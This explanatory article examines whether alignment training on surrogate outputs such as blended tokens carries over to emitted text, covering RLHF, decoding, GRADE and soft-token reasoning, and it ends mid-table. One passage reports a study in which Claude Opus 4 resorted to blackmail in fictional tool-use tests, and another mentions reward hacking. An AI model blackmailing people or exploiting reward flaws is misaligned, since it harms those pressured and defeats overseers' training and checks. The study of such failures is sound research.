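# Does alignment trained on surrogate outputs carry over to the text a model emits?

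## What is trained and what is emitted

Alignment training is the stage of a language model's development that shapes how the model behaves, such as which requests it declines and how it words its answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) framed the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. For a chatbot, behaviour is mostly text. But training often scores something other than the text users will read, such as a reply that a person wrote, a numerical blend of several words, or a sample that different software drew with different settings. The *surrogate output* is the object that training scores or optimizes in place of the text the deployed model will emit. The *emitted text* is the sequence of tokens the deployed model produces with its actual decoder, software and numerical precision. Good behaviour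 on the surrogate output may not carry over to the emitted text.

### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary made up of words, fragments of words and single characters. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on alignment training, writes the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

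$$P_\theta(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)=P_\theta(x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_3\mid x_1x_2)\cdots P_\theta(x_n\mid x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Taking the same product over the tokens of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the *policy* $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt.

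The network outputs only probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token, appends it to the text and passes the longer text back to the network. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats decoding as part of using the model, separate from alignment during training.

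The simplest decoder, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable next token. Because it considers only one token at a time, it can miss a very probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Other decoders draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after excluding the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*, so the set is larger when probability is spread over many tokens and smaller when it is concentrated on a few. Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Changing the decoder or its settings can change the text without changing the model's weights.

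Users cannot always control the decoder. Parameter support in OpenAI's programming interface differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. An outside researcher can therefore study such a model's emitted text only under the settings its maker chose.

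### How alignment training moves the probabilities

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may lead such a model to add more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable, by minimizing the loss

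$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the written reply that come before position $t$. The loss is zero when the model gives the written reply a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. Only the reply's tokens count; developers normally mask the prompt. While it computes this loss, the model emits nothing at all.

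Written replies are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The next stage uses such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that scores a reply for how well it fits the wanted behaviour. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the chance that a human rater prefers one reply to another:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

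A one-point lead in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. This chance depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward replies with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective as

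$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and replies $y$ sampled from the model. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own replies, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of reply the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, since a model trained on reward alone could collapse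 to a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This matters for everything that follows, because the solution is a spread of probability over many replies. A reply with a poor (but finite) reward keeps some chance of appearing if the reference model could produce it. RLHF can make a bad reply rare. What becomes of the remaining probability depends on the decoder.

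Training is now more complicated than these stages suggest. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and then about a million preference pairs, and added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Several recent models finish with distillation from specialist teacher models that is *on-policy*, meaning that the student model is trained on replies sampled from its current version. A single model can thus be trained on several kinds of surrogate output before release.

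### The transfer gap

The *transfer gap* is the score of a trained behaviour on the surrogate output minus its score on emitted text, for the same weights and the same prompts. Let $b(x,\cdot)$ be the score, for example 1 if a reply refuses a harmful request and 0 if it does not. Let $s_\theta$ be the distribution of surrogate outputs that training scores, and $q_\theta$ the distribution of text that the deployed model emits. Then

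$$G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim s_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,b(x,z)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,b(x,y)\Big]$$

A positive gap means the behaviour looked better in training than it is in use, and a negative gap means the reverse. The score has to make sense on both sides of the subtraction, so a training loss must be converted into a probability first. Averaging over prompts can hide large gaps on individual prompts, since a gap of +0.4 on one and −0.4 on another average to zero.

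Treating the deployed output as having its own distribution is common in the decoding literature. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes a sampling decoder as a map from the model's distribution to another one, from which the text is drawn. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) applies this idea to training. It treats each inference strategy as an operator on the policy and derives matching training updates, because ordinary losses reward making an answer more probable even when that would not change the final outcome.

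The two distributions can come apart in four places.

The outputs used in training can differ from emitted text in the form of their tokens. The text users receive consists only of hard tokens, each a single item from the vocabulary. Rafailov and colleagues note that the discreteness of language makes the RLHF objective non-differentiable, so developers cannot simply follow its gradient and typically use reinforcement learning instead. Some methods avoid the discrete choice by feeding the network soft tokens, which are weighted blends of vocabulary items. Techniques such as Gumbel-softmax can produce these blends.

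The prefix can also differ between training and deployment. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token from text someone else wrote, which is called teacher forcing. A deployed model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models* (2025) reports that a text-to-speech model predicted a larger share of tokens correctly when its context was the true recording than when it was the model's own output. Training on a mixture of both narrowed the difference. This result concerns accuracy in speech and doesn't show whether the same holds for refusals.

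The rule for choosing the output can also differ between training and deployment. Training may sample one reply at random, while the product decodes greedily or generates several replies and keeps the best.

The last place where the trained and emitted text can differ is the software that computes the probabilities. Reinforcement learning systems commonly use one program to generate replies quickly and another to update the weights. Lambert explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they use different low-level routines, numerical precision and ways of dividing work among processors. The differences are small for each token, but they compound over replies thousands of tokens long.

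All four can occur at once, so a tester who finds a gap has to change one at a time to learn which caused it.

### Failures that leave the gap at zero

What a model learns in training can carry over fully to deployment and the model can still behave badly, because the training rewarded the wrong thing. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. The emitted text showed the same preference. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". OpenAI did not measure a transfer gap, but the fault it found was in the reward, which the model had learned well. Leike and colleagues made this distinction when they separated the alignment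 of the policy from the alignment of the reward model.

The transfer gap holds the prompts fixed, so it cannot measure a failure on prompts unlike those in training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, describes such a failure. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in fictional test scenarios where it could act through software tools. The vast majority of alignment training for that generation had consisted of ordinary chat with no tool use, which had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat but was not enough for these scenarios. When the researchers reran a reduced version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which supports the paper's explanation.

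Even when the training scenarios were very close to the test, training on well-behaved replies cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the replies to include deliberation about values and ethics reduced it to 3%. The content of the training replies therefore mattered as well as their source, and a transfer gap does not measure either one.

### One model, three verdicts

The choice of output can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. A model receives a harmful request, and its first token determines whether it complies. With probability 0.6 the token is "Sorry", which is always followed by the same refusal. With probability 0.4 it is "Sure", and the model complies.

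With greedy decoding, this model says "Sorry" every time, so its measured refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) is 100%. With sampling from the unmodified probabilities, it gives a harmful reply four times in ten. The supervised loss on the written refusal is $-\ln 0.6\approx 0.51$, which is better than the 0.69 of a coin toss but well above the ideal of zero. This loss must be converted back to the probability 0.6 before it can be read as a refusal rate.

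If the surrogate score is that converted probability, the transfer gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a product that samples and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for one that decodes greedily. If training had scored greedy replies and the product then sampled, the gap would be 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. The weights are the same in all three cases. A refusal probability of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that training is unfinished. If the reference model refuses half the time and a refusal earns about $0.4\beta$ more reward than compliance, 0.6 is the optimum of the standard objective.

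The example favors greedy decoding, but a small change reverses the result. Suppose the model splits its refusals between two openings, "Sorry" and "I can't", with probability 0.3 each, and "Sure" keeps probability 0.4. The model still refuses 60% of the time under sampling. But "Sure" is now the most probable single token, so greedy decoding complies every time, and the gap for the greedy product changes from −0.4 to +0.6.

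## Sentiment tuning through blended tokens

GRADE is a method for training a language model on weighted blends of tokens instead of ordinary text. Nel (2026) proposed it as a replacement for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF and tested it on the small task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The best version scored well, but the experiment gives only indirect evidence on whether a reward earned with blends carries over to the text the model emits.

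### Why sampling blocks the gradient

A neural network learns by backpropagation, which works back from a score through every step of the calculation to find how a small change in each weight would change the score. The resulting gradient points in the direction of improvement. This works only if every step responds smoothly to small changes, and picking a token does not. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.60 and the decoder picks it. At 0.61, the pick and the reward would almost certainly have been the same. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and undefined where the pick flips.

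Policy gradient methods never differentiate through the pick. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, samples a reply, scores it and relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards. Replies that score above the baseline become more probable and replies that score below it become less probable. With a baseline that does not depend on the sampled reply, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. It also has high variance: any single estimate can be far off, because one number has to stand for the merit of every token in the reply. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice for RLHF, is a more elaborate relative that limits how far each update can move the policy.

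A reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute how its score would respond to a change in its input. GRADE is an attempt to use that information, whereas REINFORCE and PPO use only the score.

### Blending tokens with Gumbel-softmax

Let $\ell_i$ be the logit of token $i$, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. For each token, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest $\ell_i+g_i$ gives an exact random sample from the model's distribution. Gumbel-softmax replaces that pick with a smooth approximation:

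$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The weights $\tilde y_i$ are positive and sum to one. All the randomness is in the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the weights vary smoothly with the logits and a gradient can pass through them.

The relaxation temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally probable and the noise value for "good" happens to be 1 higher than for "bad". The weight on "good" is then 0.62 at τ = 2, 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single hard token. A low τ makes the gradient less biased but noisier, because the weights barely move for most draws of the noise and jump for a few. Nel's schedule starts with a high τ for smooth gradients and lowers it during training.

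Networks represent each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. GRADE gives a blend the weighted average of the embeddings,

$$\tilde e=\sum_i \tilde y_i\,E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The language model receives this average in place of a real token's embedding and computes the logits for the next position from it, and so on to the end of the reply. The reward model receives the same weights applied to its own embeddings, so the two models must share a vocabulary. To save memory, Nel blended only the 256 most probable tokens at each position.

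### How a blend can mislead a reward model

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* that reward models are trained on ordinary text, not blended tokens, so their feedback is reliable only when a blend is close to a real token.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a reward model scores the word "good" at 1, "bad" at 0, and an even blend of the two at 0.9. The policy emits each word half the time. If the blend uses the policy's own probabilities as weights, with no noise, training records a reward of 0.9. The emitted words score 0.5 on average, so the transfer gap is +0.4.

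The error also affects where training ends up. Let $w$ be the weight on "good", and suppose the reward model's scores follow the curve $r(w)=2.6w-1.6w^2$, which passes through all three values. The curve peaks at $w\approx0.81$, so training on blends would settle there, and the model would still emit "bad" about one time in five. On real text, a policy that always emitted "good" would earn the highest reward.

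Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, derived a limit on the size of this error while working on image generators. For a single token and a smooth scoring function $f$ whose curvature never exceeds $L$,

$$\Big|f(\tilde e)-\mathbb{E}_j\big[f(e_j)\big]\Big|\le\frac{L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_j\|e_j-\tilde e\|^2$$

Here $\tilde e$ is the average embedding under the model's own probabilities, and $e_j$ is the embedding of a sampled token. The left side is the size of the transfer gap for that token. In the example, the curvature is 3.2 and the variance of an even choice between 0 and 1 is 0.25, so the limit is 0.4, equal to the gap found above. If the policy sampled "good" 99% of the time, the gap would be 0.016. Blends can safely stand in for sampled tokens when the model is nearly certain of each token, or when the reward model responds to blends almost linearly.

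### Hard tokens forward, soft gradients backward

GRADE has a second variant, GRADE-STE, which uses the straight-through estimator. At each position it computes

$$y^{\text{STE}}=y^{\text{hard}}-\text{sg}(\tilde y)+\tilde y$$

where $y^{\text{hard}}$ puts all the weight on the largest entry of the blend, and sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward calculation the two copies of $\tilde y$ cancel, and both networks receive an ordinary hard token. In the backward calculation only the last term responds to changes, so the gradient flows as though the token had been a blend.

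This corrects the score but not the gradient. In the example, the reward curve has a slope of −0.6 at "good" and 2.6 at "bad". The simplest straight-through estimator passes these slopes directly to the policy's probabilities. If the policy emits "good" with probability $p$, the average gradient is

$$p\,(-0.6)+(1-p)\,(2.6)=2.6-3.2p$$

which again reaches zero at $p\approx0.81$. The correct value is 1 for every $p$, since the expected reward of emitted words is just $p$. Training stalls at the same policy as before. This time the recorded reward is 0.81 and the emitted words also earn 0.81, so the transfer gap is zero. The faulty gradient costs reward in training and in deployment alike, and a comparison of the two scores would not reveal it.

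Tejaswi and colleagues named both errors. The *vocabulary error* is the distance from a soft input to the nearest real token. The *approximation error* is the distance between the hard token that the reward model scores and the blend that carries the gradient. Both tend to grow as the model becomes less certain. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) adds that a reward model's gradients for individual tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning, even though its inputs are ordinary text.

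One way to limit the damage from a bad gradient is to use it only to divide credit among the tokens in a reply. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this within group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an ordinary policy gradient method that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. GRPO normally gives every token in a reply equal credit. Hu and colleagues used straight-through gradients to weight the tokens unequally, keeping the weights positive with an average of one. A bad gradient can then favour the wrong token, but it cannot change whether the reply is reinforced or discouraged. Across four starting models from the Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B families, the method had higher average scores than plain GRPO on the training reward model and on three outside benchmarks.

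### The GRADE experiment

Nel trained a small set of weights added to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, rather than the whole network. The prompts were the beginnings of film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary, plus a classifier trained on IMDB's positive and negative labels.

Separate parts of the dataset supplied 5,000 reviews for the reward model, 10,000 for training the policy, 2,000 for validation and 25,000 for a single test at the end. Each reply had at most 64 new tokens. Training lasted 250 steps of 16 prompts each, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

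| Method | Tokens used in training | Reward late in training | Best validation reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | Hard, with soft gradients | about 0.75 | 0.686 | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | Hard | about 0.55 | 0.654 | 0.617 |
| Plain GRADE | Soft | about 0.35 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| PPO | Hard | about 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.510 |

GRADE-STE beat PPO by 50% and REINFORCE by 24% in relative terms. Plain GRADE, the only method whose reward model scored blended tokens, did worse than REINFORCE.

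### What the rewards reveal about blends

Nel lists the difference between soft training and hard testing as an open concern, but suggests that GRADE-STE's strong test result makes it look manageable. The result can't support this suggestion, because GRADE-STE already produces hard tokens during training and its reward model scores those tokens. Its success is evidence that a biased gradient can still be useful, but it doesn't show that a behaviour learned on blended tokens carries over to words.

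Plain GRADE does switch from blended tokens in training to emitted words at test, and its reward unexpectedly rose, from about 0.35 late in training to 0.590 on the test. The prompts also changed, so this rise of about 0.24 is not a proper transfer gap. But the other three methods faced the same change of prompts, and their test rewards were only about 0.01 to 0.07 above their late training rewards. Most likely, the reward model scored the blends lower than the words the same policy emitted, which would make the transfer gap negative, at very roughly −0.2. The training figures are approximate, so the gap's sign is more reliable than its size.

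The blends in this experiment were also far more mixed than Nel intended. The schedule was meant to lower τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, with τ at about 1.82. This difference has a large effect when the vocabulary is large. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 255 tokens in the blend share the remaining 0.1 equally, then, ignoring the noise, the favoured token makes up only 16% of the blend at τ = 2 and 22% at τ = 1.82, but more than 99.9% at τ = 0.5. Even a confident prediction therefore became a blend of mostly other tokens. Plain GRADE's poor result is weak evidence of how a relaxation would perform near the planned final temperature.

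Nel also reports a "generalization gap", which in the results table is the best validation reward minus the test reward. It is −0.077 for GRADE-STE and +0.063 for PPO. Both rewards come from emitted text, so the gap compares two sets of reviews and doesn't measure how well training on blends carries over to text. A separate chart plots training reward minus validation reward, which stays negative for the GRADE variants. Nel reads this as a sign that soft tokens prevent overfitting. For plain GRADE, though, the training reward comes from blends and the validation reward from text, so a reward model that scores blends lower than text would produce the same pattern.

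Nel also doesn't state how many random seeds the experiment used. The significance tests compare rewards from each method's last 50 training steps, the final 20%. Neighbouring steps of one run use almost the same weights, so these steps aren't independent trials and can't show whether a second run would rank the methods in the same order. The test rewards have large margins, such as 0.763 ± 0.344. These presumably describe the spread between individual replies, since an average over 25,000 reviews would have a much smaller margin. They don't measure variation between training runs either.

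The only evaluator Nel names is the reward model used in training. Keeping the test reviews separate guards against memorized prompts, but not against a policy that produces phrases this classifier overrates. GRADE-STE also moved furthest from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero, though REINFORCE may have needed more than 250 steps.

The gradient measurements partly contradict the theory behind the method. Nel argues that, under mild conditions, a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has more variance than a REINFORCE gradient. The reported values are 0.003 for GRADE-STE, 0.050 for REINFORCE and 68.44 for plain GRADE, whose gradients sometimes exploded. Nel blames a mismatch between soft and hard tokens during training, but plain GRADE uses no hard tokens while it trains, so this explanation is hard to follow. The paper also calls these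 figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. Raw variance can be low just because the gradients are small, and the optimizer rescales them anyway, so the spread relative to the average gradient would be more informative.

### An earlier drop from soft to hard messages

The problem predates large language models. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained two small networks to invent a code. The sender received an image and composed a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The receiver used the message to find the image among 127 others.

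When the networks trained with Gumbel-softmax blends were tested with discrete symbols, their success rate dropped by up to 20%. Havrylov and Titov gave two reasons. Blends can carry much more information than single symbols, so the sender could rely on details that disappeared at test time. The receiver also processed the message one symbol at a time, and discrete symbols could produce a completely different sequence of internal states. Both reasons could apply to plain GRADE, whose language model continues from its own blends and might learn to store information in them.

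They switched to the straight-through version, which uses discrete symbols in training as well. To check whether its biased gradient was still useful, they estimated the angle between it and the true gradient. After 400 updates the angle was acute more than 99% of the time, so a small step in that direction would nearly always have improved the objective. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, though it did better when messages were limited to one symbol, possibly because its lack of bias mattered more than its noise in that case.

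### Speech: the reward fell, the audio hardly changed

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduces DiffRO, a method that uses Gumbel-softmax to train a text-to-speech system. The system's language model produces speech tokens, which stand for short pieces of sound, and two further networks turn them into audio. Scoring audio is slow, so DiffRO scores the tokens instead. Its main reward is the probability that a speech recognizer assigns to the intended text, given the tokens. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) writes the sampling step in its hard form, so the reward model there receives hard tokens, as in GRADE-STE.

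Better pronunciation carried over to the audio. The word error rate fell from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. Gao and colleagues measured this by running separate recognizers on the finished audio, so it is stronger evidence of transfer than Nel's test reward. Accuracy for sad Chinese speech rose from 52% to 76%, but their emotion results are weaker evidence because the classifier that judged the speech had also supplied the emotion labels for training the reward model.

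The result was different for sound quality. Gao and colleagues trained the model toward target quality scores, some deliberately poor, then scored the tokens, the audio, and the tokens from re-encoding the audio.

| Target | Score from generated tokens | Score from audio | Score from re-encoded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
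| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the score on the tokens fell by 1.62 points, while the score on the audio fell by 0.07. Different software produced the two scores, which could explain part of the gap. The reward model, which scored the original tokens, also scored the tokens re-encoded from the audio, and their score fell by 0.41. By the reward model's scores, about a quarter of the trained change remained after the tokens were converted to audio and back.

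Gao and colleagues explain that the networks that produce the sound were trained on clean audio and remove noise. The loss therefore occurred at a stage after the tokens and doesn't measure the difference between soft and hard tokens. But it shows that a surrogate score can badly misrepresent the output when a later component undoes the effect of training.

*CosyVoice 3* (2025) adopted DiffRO, with a KL penalty, in a larger speech system. *RRPO* (2025) warns that such direct optimization is prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. It proposes making the reward model more robust.

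### Images and text respond differently

Zhu and colleagues made the closest comparison of soft and hard outputs. Their generator produces all the tokens of an image in one step, and a decoder network turns the tokens into pixels. They decoded 128 images both from sampled tokens and from blends of tokens weighted by the generator's probabilities. The two versions looked almost identical, with a mean squared difference of about 0.000006. Making the blends more diffuse during training worsened stability and image quality.

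The limit on the error predicts this close match because this generator is nearly certain of every token. Always choosing its most probable token gave almost the same image quality as sampling. The match was measured in pixels rather than rewards, but reward training through the blends also raised rewards on finished images. When Zhu and colleagues tuned a generator on one measure of human preference alone, its score rose from 27.14 to 33.89, so the trained preference transferred. However, the reward also caused the images to become oversaturated and their statistical distance from a reference set of real photographs to rise from 24.15 to 38.40.

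They doubted that language would behave like this, because one wrong word can make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning, while a few wrong image tokens usually leave a picture looking much the same. Their soft blends also gave better images than the straight-through estimator throughout training, which reverses Nel's ranking.

Tejaswi and colleagues found that straight-through gradients scored higher than soft inputs at a low sampling temperature and lower at a higher one. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill in several positions at a time. Most of their tests left the model's weights unchanged and used the reward gradient to steer each reply as the model produced it. They then scored the final text, made up of discrete tokens. On prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, the best of four replies averaged 2.95 with straight-through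 gradients and 2.19 with soft inputs at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.7, the averages were 3.62 with straight-through gradients and 3.95 with soft inputs.

At the low temperature, straight-through gradients beat soft inputs only on the best of the four replies. Averaged over all four, soft inputs did as well or slightly better. A separate judge model also scored the two similarly, giving straight-through 4.19 and soft 4.12 at the low temperature and both 4.22 at the higher one. Tejaswi and colleagues' own method mixes the two inputs, using mostly soft ones where the model is confident and mostly hard ones where it is not. It had the highest score from the separate judge in all six combinations of benchmark and temperature.

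These tests rank steering methods by the text they produce. They don't compare the reward for each blend of tokens with the reward for the text that replaced it, so they don't show how large the transfer gap is.

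## Reasoning trained on blended tokens and run on ordinary ones

Plain GRADE gave only indirect evidence about the switch from blended tokens to text, because its training and test rewards came from different prompts. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the switch more cleanly on mathematics in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*. They trained models to reason in soft (blended) tokens, then ran the same weights on the same problems with both soft and hard (ordinary) tokens. Switching to hard tokens barely lowered scores, and under greedy decoding it usually raised them slightly.

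### How noise makes blended reasoning trainable

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In soft thinking, each reasoning step passes the next one a blend of tokens, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, instead of a single token. The model then writes its answer in ordinary (hard) tokens.

In soft thinking, the same prompt always produces the same chain of blends, so reinforcement learning has no alternative chains to compare. Developers could instead backpropagate through the whole chain, but this takes so much computation that an earlier method, Coconut, used only six continuous steps.

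Butt and colleagues added random noise to each blend:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\sigma\varepsilon_t,\qquad h_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,E_i,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$, $E_i$ is its embedding and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each noisy step now has a probability density, which is the ordinary bell curve centred on the blend:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\tilde h_t\mid x,\tilde h_{<t})=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|\tilde h_t-h_t\|^2+\text{constant}$$

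The log-probability of the noisy input replaces a hard token's log-probability in REINFORCE. Suppose embeddings had a single coordinate, with "good" at 1 and "bad" at 0. The blend is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2, and it moves the input to 0.7. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the blend is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.2² = 5. If the chain ends in a better answer than average, the update moves the blend toward 0.7, which puts more weight on "good".

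Unlike GRADE, this method needs only a score for the final answer, which consists of hard tokens in both training and use, so no reward model has to score blended tokens.

### The same model run both ways

Butt and colleagues compared three kinds of training. Hard training sampled ordinary reasoning tokens at a temperature of 1. Soft training used blended tokens at τ = 0.5 with added noise. "Fuzzy" training used the same noise but set τ to 0.0001, which puts nearly all the weight on one token. The model made 32 attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the requested format earned 10, and the baseline for each attempt was the average reward of the other 31.

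They trained Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR), Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH. All three models were instruction-tuned, and they ran each setup with three different random seeds. The tests were GSM8K's school word problems, 500 harder problems from MATH, and 675 olympiad problems.

Every trained model then reasoned in hard, fuzzy and soft tokens, with and without randomness. For hard tokens, this meant sampling at a temperature of 1 or decoding greedily. For the other two, it meant adding the noise or leaving it out. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved at least once in 32 attempts. These are the percentages for Llama 3B on MATH-500 after training on MATH:

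| Reasoning at test time | Untrained | Hard training | Fuzzy training | Soft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, greedy, pass@1 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| Hard, sampled, pass@1 | 25.2 | 47.9 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Hard, sampled, pass@32 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Fuzzy, no noise, pass@1 | 37.8 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| Fuzzy, noise, pass@1 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| Fuzzy, noise, pass@32 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
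| Soft, no noise, pass@1 | 37.2 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 43.2 |
| Soft, noise, pass@1 | 33.1 | 46.8 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Soft, noise, pass@32 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 80.2 |

The last column gives a proper transfer gap, and its sign depends on the decoder. The soft-trained model solved 42.0% of the problems under its training conditions, soft tokens with noise. It solved 44.5% with greedy hard tokens, a gap of −2.5 points, and 39.1% with sampled hard tokens, a gap of +2.9 points.

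The comparisons covered five soft-trained combinations of model and training set, each evaluated on three tests. Greedy hard reasoning beat noisy soft reasoning in all 15 comparisons. Sampled hard reasoning did worse than noisy soft reasoning in all 12 comparisons with the two smaller models, but slightly better with Llama 8B.

Moving from noisy blends to greedy hard tokens removes both the noise and the blending. Comparing greedy hard reasoning with noise-free soft reasoning isolates the effect of blending. Across the 15 comparisons, hard tokens scored between 0.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher. Noise could have a much larger effect. The soft-trained Llama 8B solved 82.6% of the GSM8K test with greedy hard tokens, 81.6% with noise-free blends and 69.0% with noisy blends.

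The improvement from soft training also carried over to ordinary tokens. In the table, soft training raised the noise-free soft score by 6.0 points over the untrained model and the greedy hard score by 6.5. Butt and colleagues selected each soft-trained model's checkpoint by its noise-free soft score, so the selection didn't favour hard reasoning.

### Soft training against hard training

In Butt and colleagues' results, soft training followed by hard reasoning is the best combination on pass@32, but the pass@1 results are more mixed, though they describe it as the best overall. The next table gives MATH-500 scores for hard reasoning only.

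| Model and training set | Greedy pass@1: untrained / hard / soft training | Pass@32: untrained / hard / soft training |
|---|---|---|
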